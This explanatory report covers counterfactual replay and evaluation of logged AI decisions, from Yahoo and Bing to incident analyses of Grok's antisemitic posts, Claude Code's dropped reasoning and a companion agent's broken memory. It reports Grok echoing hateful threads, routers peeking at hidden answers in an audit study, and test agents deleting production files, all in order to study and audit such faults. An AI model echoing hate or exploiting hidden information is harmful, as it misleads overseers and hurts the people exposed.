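Even a complete record of the features does not include what would have happened after a different choice. If Yahoo showed a visitor an article about football, the log cannot show whether she would have clicked on one about tax.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided this problem for the main story on Yahoo's front page. For a small part of the traffic, Yahoo picked the story uniformly at random from the available articles and logged the visitor's features, the article and whether the visitor clicked. To evaluate a candidate rule, the researchers run it on each logged visit and keep the event only if the rule picks the logged article. The click rate over the kept events is their estimate of the rule's click rate. They call this replay, although only the candidate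 rule is run and the visitor's response comes from the log.

The method works because the random draw ignores the visitor. With *K* articles to choose from, the logged article matches the rule's pick with probability 1/*K*, whoever the visitor is and whatever she would have clicked on. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and in each of them the visitor really did see the article that the rule would have picked. In symbols, let *v* be the visitor's features, *a* the logged article, π(*v*) the rule's pick and *r*(*v*, *a*) the response to article *a*. Then

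E[ 1{*a* = π(*v*)} × *r*(*v*, *a*) ] = (1/*K*) × E[ *r*(*v*, π(*v*)) ]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the articles match and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the share of events kept, 1/*K*, leaves the rule's true average.

Without the random draw, this method would not give a reliable estimate. Suppose Yahoo had shown football mostly to football fans, and the candidate rule shows football to everyone. Most of the kept events would come from fans, and the estimate would be too high.

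The main test used about 40 million events from 1 to 10 November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment. Replay keeps one event in 20, or around two million. At a hypothetical click rate of 4%, the standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points, so Yahoo still had enough data after discarding the rest.

Li and colleagues compared the offline estimates with live click rates from a separate group of visitors, who were shown the article with the highest estimated click rate at the time. The two were very close, both for individual articles and for the article-selection rule as a whole on each of the ten days. They showed this agreement only in graphs, because they published relative click rates to protect business information. They also had to count a visitor's repeated views of one article as a single visit, because people who keep seeing an article may become less likely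 to click on it.

In live traffic, Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log didn't record when. To check whether this made comparisons between algorithms unreliable, Li and colleagues computed the daily ratio of offline to live click rates for several learning algorithms and plotted one algorithm's ratios against another's. If the rules affected all algorithms equally, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms and 1.113 for a comparison with a fully personalised one. The researchers conclude that the method still compares algorithms reliably, but the second slope suggests some caution when two algorithms differ by only a few per cent.

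### Bing: changing one step in a chain

Discarding 19 of every 20 events wastes data, and few services would accept uniformly random choices for long. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) developed a less wasteful method for advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing.

They describe the system as a chain. A user's query determines the eligible ads and their bids. Statistical models score the ads, and the scores and bids determine which ads appear, where, and at what price. The user then clicks or doesn't. Microsoft's engineers wrote every step up to the click, so they could rerun those steps with a new scoring model and obtain a new page, but they couldn't rerun the process to find out how the user would have responded to it.

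Reweighting avoids having to. The probability of a whole logged case is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If only one step changes, all the others cancel in the ratio of new to old probabilities, including the unknown probability of a click. Let *oᵢ* be the outcome of logged case *i*, *sᵢ* the choice made at the changed step and *kᵢ* the information available to that step. Then

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *oᵢ* × *p*new(*sᵢ* | *kᵢ*) / *p*old(*sᵢ* | *kᵢ*)

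Each case is weighted by how much more or less often the new rule would produce it than the old rule. Yahoo's method is close to a special case in which the old probability is 1/*K* and the new one is either 1 or 0, so each event has a weight of *K* or 0.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example can fit only one record in the model's input and chooses that record's type at random. Reviewers later mark each decision right or wrong. The log holds 1,000 claims, and a new rule would choose among the same types with different probabilities.

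| Record in the input | Claims | Wrong decisions | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster's note | 600 | 120 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 40 |
| Claimant's letter | 300 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 30 |
| Medical report | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

The old rule led to 155 wrong decisions in 1,000, or 15.5%. The estimate for the new rule is (40 + 30 + 25)/1,000 = 9.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 12%. Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. Three more errors among the 100 claims with a medical report would have raised it to 11%.

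Bottou and colleagues tested the method on reserves, the minimum scores that ads need to appear above the search results. For each page view, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and used them to predict the effect of raising or lowering all reserves. Over the same period, Bing ran a second group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the predictions.

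Compared with the unmodified system, the randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the results, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

This is stronger evidence than Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, since Bing measured the alternative in live use. But the feedback limit also applies to this prediction. Bottou and colleagues randomised single page views, so their estimates exclude the effects of users learning to ignore ads or advertisers changing their bids.

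### An option with no logged cases

Now suppose the insurer's new rule replaces medical reports with police reports, which the old rule never selected. The adjuster's notes and claimants' letters still contribute 0.2 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 7 percentage points of wrong decisions. For the other half of the claims, the new rule would use police reports, and the log contains no decisions made with them. Their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the new rule's overall error rate could be anything from 7% to 57%. Logging more claims under the old rule would not narrow that range. The formula also fails for police reports, because the weight would be 0.5 divided by 0.

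To evaluate a new rule from the old rule's logs, any option the new rule might choose must have had some chance of selection under the old rule in the same circumstances. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. If the old rule selected police reports only for car accident claims, its logs provide no evidence about the effect of a police report on water damage claims.

Very small probabilities are nearly as bad as zero, because they produce very large weights. Bottou and colleagues drop cases whose weight exceeds a limit and add a bound for what those cases could have contributed, similar to the 7% to 57% range above. They report this uncertainty separately from ordinary sampling error, so engineers can see whether they need more data of the same kind, because sampling error dominates, or need to randomise differently, because the bound does.

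Many rankers make no random choices, so for a given request the logged ranking had a probability of 1 and every other ranking had a probability of 0. The usual weights therefore can't evaluate a rule that ranks differently. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) bases its weights on clicks instead of whole rankings. This may help where users click on items, but a model that reads a set of documents produces no clicks.

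### Logging a retrieval step

A retrieval or ranking step that feeds a language model raises the same problem, with documents in place of ads. Investigators don't always need reweighting there, because they can often rerun the model with other documents. Logged probabilities become valuable when the provider has withdrawn the model, or when the outcome depends on something nobody can rerun, such as whether a customer accepted the answer.

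To keep both routes open, the step has to log:

- the request, its time and the versions of the code and the document collection;
- every candidate, including those it passed over, with the exact text at the time;
- each candidate's score, and any filter that removed it;
- the probability of the selection, given the candidates;
- the selected documents in the order and form in which they reached the model;
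- the decision and the later outcome, under an identifier that links them to the request.

With the candidates and scores, an investigator can run another ranking rule and find the requests for which the input would change. The investigator can then use the probabilities and outcomes to estimate whether the change would have helped.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, an early system that logged both the features and the probability of each choice. The service records each decision as it makes it, adds the outcome to the record later, and is meant to make the whole process reproducible.

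The probability is easy to get wrong when a step selects several documents. Suppose it draws two of three documents one after the other, with starting probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The probability of drawing A then B is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and the probability of drawing B then A is 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.21. The pair's probability is their sum, about 0.51, whereas multiplying 0.5 by 0.3 gives 0.15. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) computes such probabilities exactly by working through the possible subsets instead of every order. For eight documents, that means 256 subsets instead of 40,320 orders. If the order of the documents affects the model, the investigator also needs the probability of the order.

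Yahoo's method also becomes impractical when the system selects a set of documents. There are 15,504 ways to choose five documents out of 20, so a log of 40 million uniformly random choices would leave only about 2,600 matches.

The logged probability must also be the probability of what finally reached the model. In large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking after the ranker has run. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta (2026) write in *Beyond IPS* that the probabilities of the final choices are usually neither logged nor well defined. They instead train a model to predict clicks and apply it to the ads that each candidate rule would have shown. A second model estimates how often those ads differ from anything in the log. If the share is large, they recommend a live test, because the click predictions would be mostly guesswork. A retrieval pipeline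 that removes duplicates or shortens documents after ranking can lack these probabilities too.

Some researchers estimate missing probabilities afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates them for a health coach's choices of tool and style. Its estimates for the tool choice had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. Errors of that size matter most for rare choices, because estimating a true probability of 0.10 as 0.25 cuts the weight of a case from 10 to 4. The study limits its claims to single conversation turns. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines data from a randomised experiment with usage logs in which the choice of language model was correlated with other causes of the outcome.

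*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on selecting context for a language model. It studies assistants that store hundreds of notes about past conversations and retrieve a few for each question. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, the retriever never selected 61 of the 113 notes that the questions required. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, it missed 67% of the required notes. Methods that estimate a note's value from retrieval logs tend to give these missed notes a value near zero, as they would a useless note, so an assistant that deletes low-value notes could delete essential ones.

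Randomly removing notes from the store doesn't solve this, because removing a note the retriever would have missed anyway changes nothing. In Behnam and Wang's tests, 52% of these random removals left the retrieved notes unchanged. They therefore reserve some places in the model's input for notes drawn at random with known probabilities. With two reserved places, 90 runs and a pool of 32 notes, each note appears five or six times. On LongMemEval, this raised the chance that the estimates would rank a required note above an unneeded one from 54% to 66% (guessing would give 50%). The improvement came almost entirely from notes the retriever had never selected.

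These results show that known randomisation can supply the missing evidence, but they do not yet show that it would work in a live assistant. Behnam and Wang made sure that the pool included the relevant notes. The three practical methods they tried for choosing the pool found almost none of those notes. Their results also show a weakness in testing one document at a time. The proportion of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the input contained every required note and then jumped to 0.73, so adding one missing note may appear to do nothing while another is still absent.

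### Cached answers that arrive too early

When a log contains complete candidates and outcomes, a candidate rule might use an answer during replay that it could not have had at the time, because all the answers are already on disk. The lender's auditor made this mistake by including the salary of 6 March.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, built an audit for this problem in systems that try a cheap language model first and call a larger one only if necessary. They generate all the models' answers once and freeze them in a cache. In one routing rule, the small model answers first, and the router calls a verifier if the small model's confidence is below 0.75. If the verifier's confidence is below 0.60, the router calls the large model. The replay is supposed to reveal each cached answer only after the router has been charged for it.

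Eight checks on the recorded trace enforce this. The trace must not contain the reference answers or the outputs of later calls. Its events must have a valid form, its path must match the successful calls, and its ledger entries must be in the right order. Each revealed answer must match the cached copy for that question and model, and the answers read must be exactly those paid for. The costs must add up, and the remaining budget must equal the limit minus the spending.

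A router could still read a hidden answer undetected. To check for this, Hu and colleagues run the router twice from the same point, with the same visible information and random draws, and change only something that should still be hidden, such as the large model's answer. If the router's next action changes, it must have used the hidden information.

The eight checks caught 99.8% of the deliberately inserted faults that appeared in the trace, but none of the unrecorded peeks. Adding the paired runs caught 99.8% of the peeks too, with no false alarms on valid traces. The faults were serious enough to affect conclusions. In a separate set of 2,304 corrupted comparisons between routing rules, recomputing the result from the valid record changed the conclusion in 784 (34%).

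Passing the audit covers only the hidden information that the auditors thought to change. Tests that changed one hidden field at a time never caught a router that reacts only to a particular combination of two fields, while changing both together caught 99.3% of such cases. Hu and colleagues also trust the recorder and the process that filled the cache, so an answer that was already wrong when it was cached could pass every check.

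## Grok in July 2025 and Claude Code in 2026: faults in how the prompt was put together

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X for several hours. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Both companies reported that the language model had not changed. Software had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, the text that the model receives. One of three causes of Claude Code's problems was software that kept removing the model's record of its earlier reasoning.

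### How software assembles a prompt

A user types one message, and the model receives it inside a much longer text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's computer, the client, sends a request to OpenAI's server. The server arranges the prompt in this order:

- a system message, which the server supplies;
- definitions of the tools the model may use, such as a web search;
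- instructions for the particular model, which come with the client unless the user replaces them;
- rules about which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission;
- the user's standing instructions, which the client gathers from several places;
- the current folder and command-line program;
- the user's message.

When the model calls a tool, the client runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. One user message can trigger hundreds of these rounds. The user's next message goes after all of them, so the prompt grows until the software replaces it with a shorter version. The prompt for a social network bot must also include the post the bot is answering and the thread around it.

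Few people see the finished prompt. Codex users don't write it word for word, and OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning, so the client stores and returns text that the user can't read. The server may also edit the prompt after it leaves the client. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes old tool results or old reasoning at this stage, while the client keeps the full history. A developer who audits only the client's history would then be checking different text from what the model received. The server's response lists how much it removed, which is a good reason to log responses as well as requests.

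Company staff can face similar obstacles. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which concerns earlier server faults, privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A stored prompt would not have exposed this fault, because a correct prompt had been sent to the wrong server.

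Published prompts help only partly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing their system prompts and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's published prompts left out the tool descriptions.

### Grok's old instructions

xAI explained the July 2025 incident in a statement, which *Groks instructies* reposts. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added eleven lines of discarded instructions to the prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, a little over 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the same account. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily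 Lim, wrote that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data. She located the fault in the software that connects the bot to X.

To find the harmful text, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed three of the eleven lines:

- one told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct;
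- one told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them;
- one told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI's explanation is that these lines made Grok favour an engaging reply over its other values and echo whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech. The company did not publish the threads it used, the number of reruns or the rate of bad replies with and without each line. Nor did it state that it removed the lines one at a time, though that is the usual procedure.

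After deleting all eleven lines, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This is close to the right baseline for testing whether the update caused them. But xAI published no results from the simulation, and it had also rebuilt the surrounding system, so even if the bad replies stopped, the deletion might not be the only reason.

A line in Grok's published instructions may instead have caused the posts. PolitiFact reports that xAI added the line, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, over the 4 July weekend. According to LAist, xAI removed it on 8 July, the same day it switched off the bot. Both the published line and the old instructions were therefore in the prompt when the posts appeared, and both were gone soon afterwards. The timing makes the old instructions the more likely cause, because the worst posts came within a day of their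 return, but both could have contributed. To separate the two effects, xAI would have needed to test the prompt with both, with each alone and with neither, the same four-way comparison as for the insurer's new ordering and new summaries. xAI did not mention the published line in its statement.

xAI's explanation also fits some posts better than others. Engadget notes that in some cases Grok produced Nazi references without any prompting from users. An instruction to mirror the thread does not easily explain those.

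Retrieved text caused a separate problem in Grok 4, a new version that Musk announced the day after the incident. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes about Grok and answered "Hitler". xAI responded by adding an instruction not to trust or search outside sources on questions about Grok's identity (Willison, 2025). Replaying that answer would require the search results from that time, because coverage of the first incident had become part of the input.

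### What removing a line can show

A removal test compares the full prompt with the same prompt minus one line. If bad replies become rarer without the line, it contributed to them, given everything else in the prompt. The test can mislead when lines act together. Suppose an investigator suspects two lines, A and B, and measures how often a bot echoes extremist posts. The rates in this example are invented.

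| Lines in the prompt | If both lines are needed | If either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 2% | 40% |
| B only | 2% | 40% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |

If both lines are needed to produce the effect, removing either one cuts the rate by 38 percentage points. Each line then appears to account for the whole effect, and adding the two results gives 76 points, twice the actual effect. If either line is enough on its own, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither line caused the problem.

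Adding lines to a clean prompt one at a time is a useful complement. It would reveal that either line alone is enough in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column it would find nothing. Only a test of all four prompts distinguishes the cases. For xAI's eleven lines that would mean 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts, each with many reruns. Testing the 55 pairs is more practical, and so is testing the eight combinations of the three blamed lines. (Shapley values, which divide an effect among interacting causes, come up later with failed agent runs.)

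xAI's description suggests that its three lines did interact, since a bot that matches the tone of a hateful thread is worse if it has also been told not to worry about giving offence. The company reported no figures for any combination. Its finding that these lines mattered is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the other eight were harmless.

A removal test also doesn't show why the line was in the prompt. xAI said only that the update "triggered an unintended action". Engineers elsewhere couldn't tell from this whether the cause was a wrong setting, a forgotten branch in the code or something else.

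### Claude Code's missing reasoning

Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints to three changes, which it describes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning removed on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
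| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons and doesn't alter the prompt, but it made the other faults harder to find. From 26 March to 7 April, low effort, missing reasoning or both could have caused a user's worse results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they used.

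The missing reasoning came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has the reasons for its previous edits. The server caches a processed copy of the prompt and deletes it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole prompt again anyway, so Anthropic decided to leave out the old reasoning then. Claude Code was supposed to do this only once, but every later request also included the instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

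A user might work through five turns, take a two-hour break and come back for four more. On the ninth turn, the model should have received at least its reasoning from turns 6, 7 and 8, but it received only the most recent block. The prompt still contained the earlier edits and tool calls, but not the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. Removing the reasoning also made the cached copy unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

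The fault lasted 15 days. It got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only when someone resumed an idle session, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran on the server and only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

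Anthropic does not explain how its engineers finally reproduced the fault, but it does report that they replayed the code review. They gave the faulty code changes to an automated reviewer again, with access to the other code repositories it needed for context. The reviewer found the fault when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not report how many times the engineers reran the review or how often it raised false alarms, so this is weak evidence about the two models.

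The third change, on 16 April, was a deliberate instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

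Ordinary tests can easily miss a drop of that size. If an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks with the old prompt and 77% of another 500 with the new one, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks with both prompts would reduce that number.

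Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran to find the one that showed a drop, or that result's margin of error. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance. The same result on two models makes chance less likely, but both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt performance "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't list. The 3% drop therefore applies to that instruction in that prompt, and could be smaller or larger in another.

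### What outsiders could repeat

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had led the bot to post about "white genocide" in South Africa, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. Yet the "tell it like it is" line never appeared in the published history, according to Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated that history by hand. Nobody outside the company could have found the fault by comparing published versions.

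Reporters at the New York Times ran several of the published prompts through Grok's API and asked 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompt changes up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This shows that published instructions could shift Grok's political answers, but it doesn't test xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts, because the old instructions were not in any published prompt.

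xAI's statement lists all eleven lines, so an outsider could now add them to the prompt from early July and test Grok on surviving X threads. If Grok echoed the extremist posts, that would support xAI's account. A failure to reproduce the behavior would be only weak evidence against that account, because outsiders don't know where the code inserted the lines, which posts it retrieved or which version of the model replied.

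The effect of Claude Code's missing reasoning is easier to study from outside, because the setting that removed it is part of Anthropic's public API. An investigator could give Sonnet 4.6 the same long coding tasks in two sets of runs, keeping all the reasoning in one and only the latest block in the other. *cc compaction*, a public code repository, already uses this setting with Sonnet 4.6, but it measures tokens saved, not the quality of the work. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much missing reasoning harms the model's work, but it could not explain why Claude Code sent the wrong instruction or confirm that two internal experiments had hidden it.

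Outsiders can also copy the length limits, but Anthropic does not name the evaluation that showed the drop or the other prompt changes. Removing part of a prompt mid-conversation to test its effect has since become harder on newer models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a rule meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. If someone changes the system prompt, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning, the API returns an error or, if the developer chooses, drops that reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

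An investigator who deletes one instruction and lets the model's reasoning be dropped has made two changes. A fair comparison would remove the same reasoning from the unedited conversation, or run both versions from the first message. On some of these models, reasoning also works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so an auditor using an unlinked account can't replay a user's transcript with the reasoning intact.

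### Cut-point replay in Chronicle

Anthropic and xAI both found their faults after release. Chronicle, a tool by Chawla and Koul, is meant to test code changes before release by replaying some steps from a record and running others live. Developers mark the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle stores the input and output each time the agent reaches one of these points, and numbers the repeats so a developer can refer to, for example, the third model call in a run. In the simplest use, Chronicle replays the record up to a chosen point and runs the changed code live from there.

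The replay stops if the new code calls a recorded step a different number of times than the original run did. This check misses changes in the order of calls if the counts stay the same. An unmarked call, such as one to a database, runs live, and the developer may not notice.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents, each of which had taken an unsafe action, such as deleting a production file. A useful test should fail on the original code, pass once the code has a safeguard, and still pass after a harmless rewording. Tests using cut-point replay did this for all six agents. Tests that replayed every step from the record failed on all three versions for every agent, because the tool's code never ran.

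Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the safeguarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point replay detected 51 of them, and full replay detected none. Of the 141 undetected alterations, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, 31 changed only details that the test deliberately ignored, and none allowed the recorded unsafe action. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, safeguards and tests together, so the results do not show what share of real faults cut-point replay would catch.

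Chronicle could probably have caught the Grok fault. A developer would take a reply recorded before 7 July, serve the X posts from the record, run the new prompt-building code live and require the instructions to match an approved text. The test would catch the eleven extra lines without calling the model, provided the test environment triggered the same code as X did. The text comparison is essential because Chronicle's built-in check counts calls, and a model step served from the record would return its old, harmless reply even to the altered prompt. The system in *The Log is the Agent* looks up stored responses by a fingerprint of the whole request, so it would have found no match for the altered prompt.

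The Claude Code fault would have been harder to catch. The recording would need an idle hour followed by at least two more turns, and the developer would have to record the time separately, because Chronicle does not capture hidden inputs like the clock. The test could then check that only one request contained the instruction to remove reasoning. It would also have to run with the display settings that users had, because the changed display hid the fault. A developer who anticipated all this could have written an ordinary test, so Chronicle would be more useful after the first bad session, to stop the fault from returning.

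Such a test could not have caught the problem with the length limits, because the code inserted exactly the text that Anthropic had approved. Only live runs on thousands of tasks could reliably reveal a loss of a few per cent.

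## A companion agent's memory replayed with a different merging rule

Lita is an AI companion that chatted in Japanese with nine colleagues on their company's Slack for about a month from March 2026. It kept notes about itself and its users. When a new note repeated an old one, its software should have merged the two and treated the result as better established. Ikeda and Ishikawa, who built Lita, reported in a September 2026 audit that the software had never merged anything in two of Lita's three memory stores. As with Claude Code's missing reasoning, the fault changed what the model received without causing an error.

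Ikeda and Ishikawa then replayed the notes about Lita itself with a merging rule that could work. The replay merged between 0.5% and 63% of them, depending on who or what decided whether two notes repeated each other. The logs and code prove that the original rule failed, but with a range this wide, the replay gives only a rough idea of what a working rule would have done.

### How a note should have gained weight

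Lita's memory had three stores:

- long-term memory, for facts from conversations;
- a user model, for observations about each person, with room for three in each category;
- a self-narrative, for what Lita had "noticed" about itself, with room for 50 notes.

The user model and the self-narrative used the same merging rule. Each note started with a confidence score of 0.3. When Lita wrote a new note, the software compared it with those already stored, and a match should have raised the stored note's score by 0.1. After four merges a note would reach 0.7, and the system would label it settled. When a store was full, the software deleted the lowest-scoring note to make room.

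Before each model call, the software sorted the notes in the self-narrative by confidence and put the top eight in the prompt. The merging rule was therefore part of how the input was built, even though it ran long before many of the prompts it affected.

### A test that no two notes could pass

Two notes matched if they shared at least three words. The software found words by splitting the text at spaces, which works crudely in English. For example, "I notice small sounds at night" and "I notice small sounds in kitchens" share four words. But Japanese normally has no spaces between words, so the software treated each note as one long word, and even two identical notes would have shared only one. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the international standard for digital text, advises that finding Japanese word boundaries reliably requires a dictionary or some other mechanism.

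The records are consistent with the code. Lita wrote 402 notes about users and 184 about itself, and every one still had a confidence of 0.3. Ikeda and Ishikawa also compared all 1,225 pairs of the 50 notes left in the self-narrative and found no pair that shared a word. On their own, the scores could also mean that Lita went a month without merges because it never repeated itself, but the code rules that out. The code also contains a weekly clean-up and a routine for removing weak notes, but no other part of the program calls them.

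Other developers have found similar faults in their own systems. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory product whose developers found that all 165 learned values in their own store were still at their starting point, although every counter looked normal. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report that silent failures took up more of their time than any modelling problem when they built agent memory at IBM. In one of these failures, code that should have saved memories never ran.

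*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging every write, read, update and deletion, with its time and trigger, and notes that research papers rarely discuss such logging. Ikeda and Ishikawa say that thirty lines of Lita's write logs were enough to reveal the fault.

### What the fault did to the prompt

Because all the scores were equal, sorting by confidence didn't change the notes' order, and the prompt received the eight oldest surviving notes instead of the eight best established. For the same reason, when the software went to delete the lowest-scoring note, it deleted the oldest. The self-narrative lost 134 of its 184 notes this way. If it worked as a single queue of 50, a new note would reach the prompt only after 42 newer ones had arrived, and the software would delete it after eight more.

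The user model kept 106 of its 402 observations and discarded the other 73.6%. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked least.

The merging fault probably doesn't explain all of that loss. With room for only three observations per category, the store would tend to lose a larger share of its notes about talkative users even if the scores worked. Merging would have freed some space and protected recurring observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed only the self-narrative, so their results don't show how much of the 73.6% a working rule would have saved.

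Long-term memory, which didn't depend on the merging rule, kept all 253 of its facts, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once. Users may not have noticed the fault because they could see Lita recall facts successfully, while nothing showed them that observations had been deleted.

### "Unresolved" as an audit outcome

Ikeda and Ishikawa compared statements about Lita, some drawn from its own notes, with a user questionnaire and the system's records. They classified each statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The percentages below show where the average answer fell between the bottom and top of the scale.

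| Statement about Lita | Users' rating | Record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Remembered past talks | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept | Supported |
| Understood my interests | 50.0% | No merges; 26.4% of observations kept | Intended build-up of knowledge contradicted; understanding by other routes unresolved |
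| Changed through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | No merges | Intended process of change contradicted; change by other routes unresolved |
| Finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |

The split outcomes keep the audit's conclusions from being overstated. The merging rule never ran, but the surviving observations about users still went into prompts, so Lita could have responded to people's interests without the rule. The reasons given for unresolved outcomes distinguish statements that nobody checked from those that couldn't be settled from the records. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't test whether the users who lost the most observations gave lower ratings.

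*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes what can happen without this third category. An automated check on new software releases reported a pass for about two weeks, although one part had run none of its two tests and another had run only six of eight. The check counted violations, and a test that doesn't run finds none. Jeon fixed this by adding an "unable to determine" result, which blocks a release. An audit that counts an unchecked claim as supported makes the same mistake.

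### Replaying 184 notes

For the replay, Ikeda and Ishikawa fed the 184 notes about Lita through the merging routine again. They kept the notes, the capacity and the confidence rule, and replaced only the test for whether two notes match. The new test was a verdict from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which answered two questions about each pair:

- Strict: do the notes record the same specific discovery?
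- Looser: if one note is already stored, does the other add nothing new about Lita?

Suppose one note is about the sound of a washing machine and another is about the thickness of soba broth. They record different discoveries, so they fail the strict test, but they may pass the looser one if both show only that Lita notices small sensations.

| Matching test | Merges | Share of writes | Notes deleted | Notes settled |
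|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0 | 0% | 134 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 1 | 0.5% | 133 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, looser | 47 | 25.5% | 87 | 2 |

The replay with the original test is a useful control. It leaves 50 notes, the same number as in the real store. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash apparently lacked such a control.

With the looser test, the lowest score among the eight notes in the prompt rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so Lita would have made each of those observations at least three times. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest this may matter more than the number of merges. Few notes would have become settled, although five more would have been only one merge short.

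The jump from 1 merge to 47 comes entirely from the question put to the judge. Ikeda and Ishikawa had tried three wordings of the looser question on the 15 most similar pairs. When asked whether two notes had the same underlying theme, the judge matched all 15. When told to reject pairs about different subjects, it matched one. When asked what the notes reveal about Lita, which is the wording they adopted, it matched six. They chose this wording after seeing these results, because its match rate fell steadily as pairs became less similar. That is a sensible reason, but another investigator could have defended a different wording.

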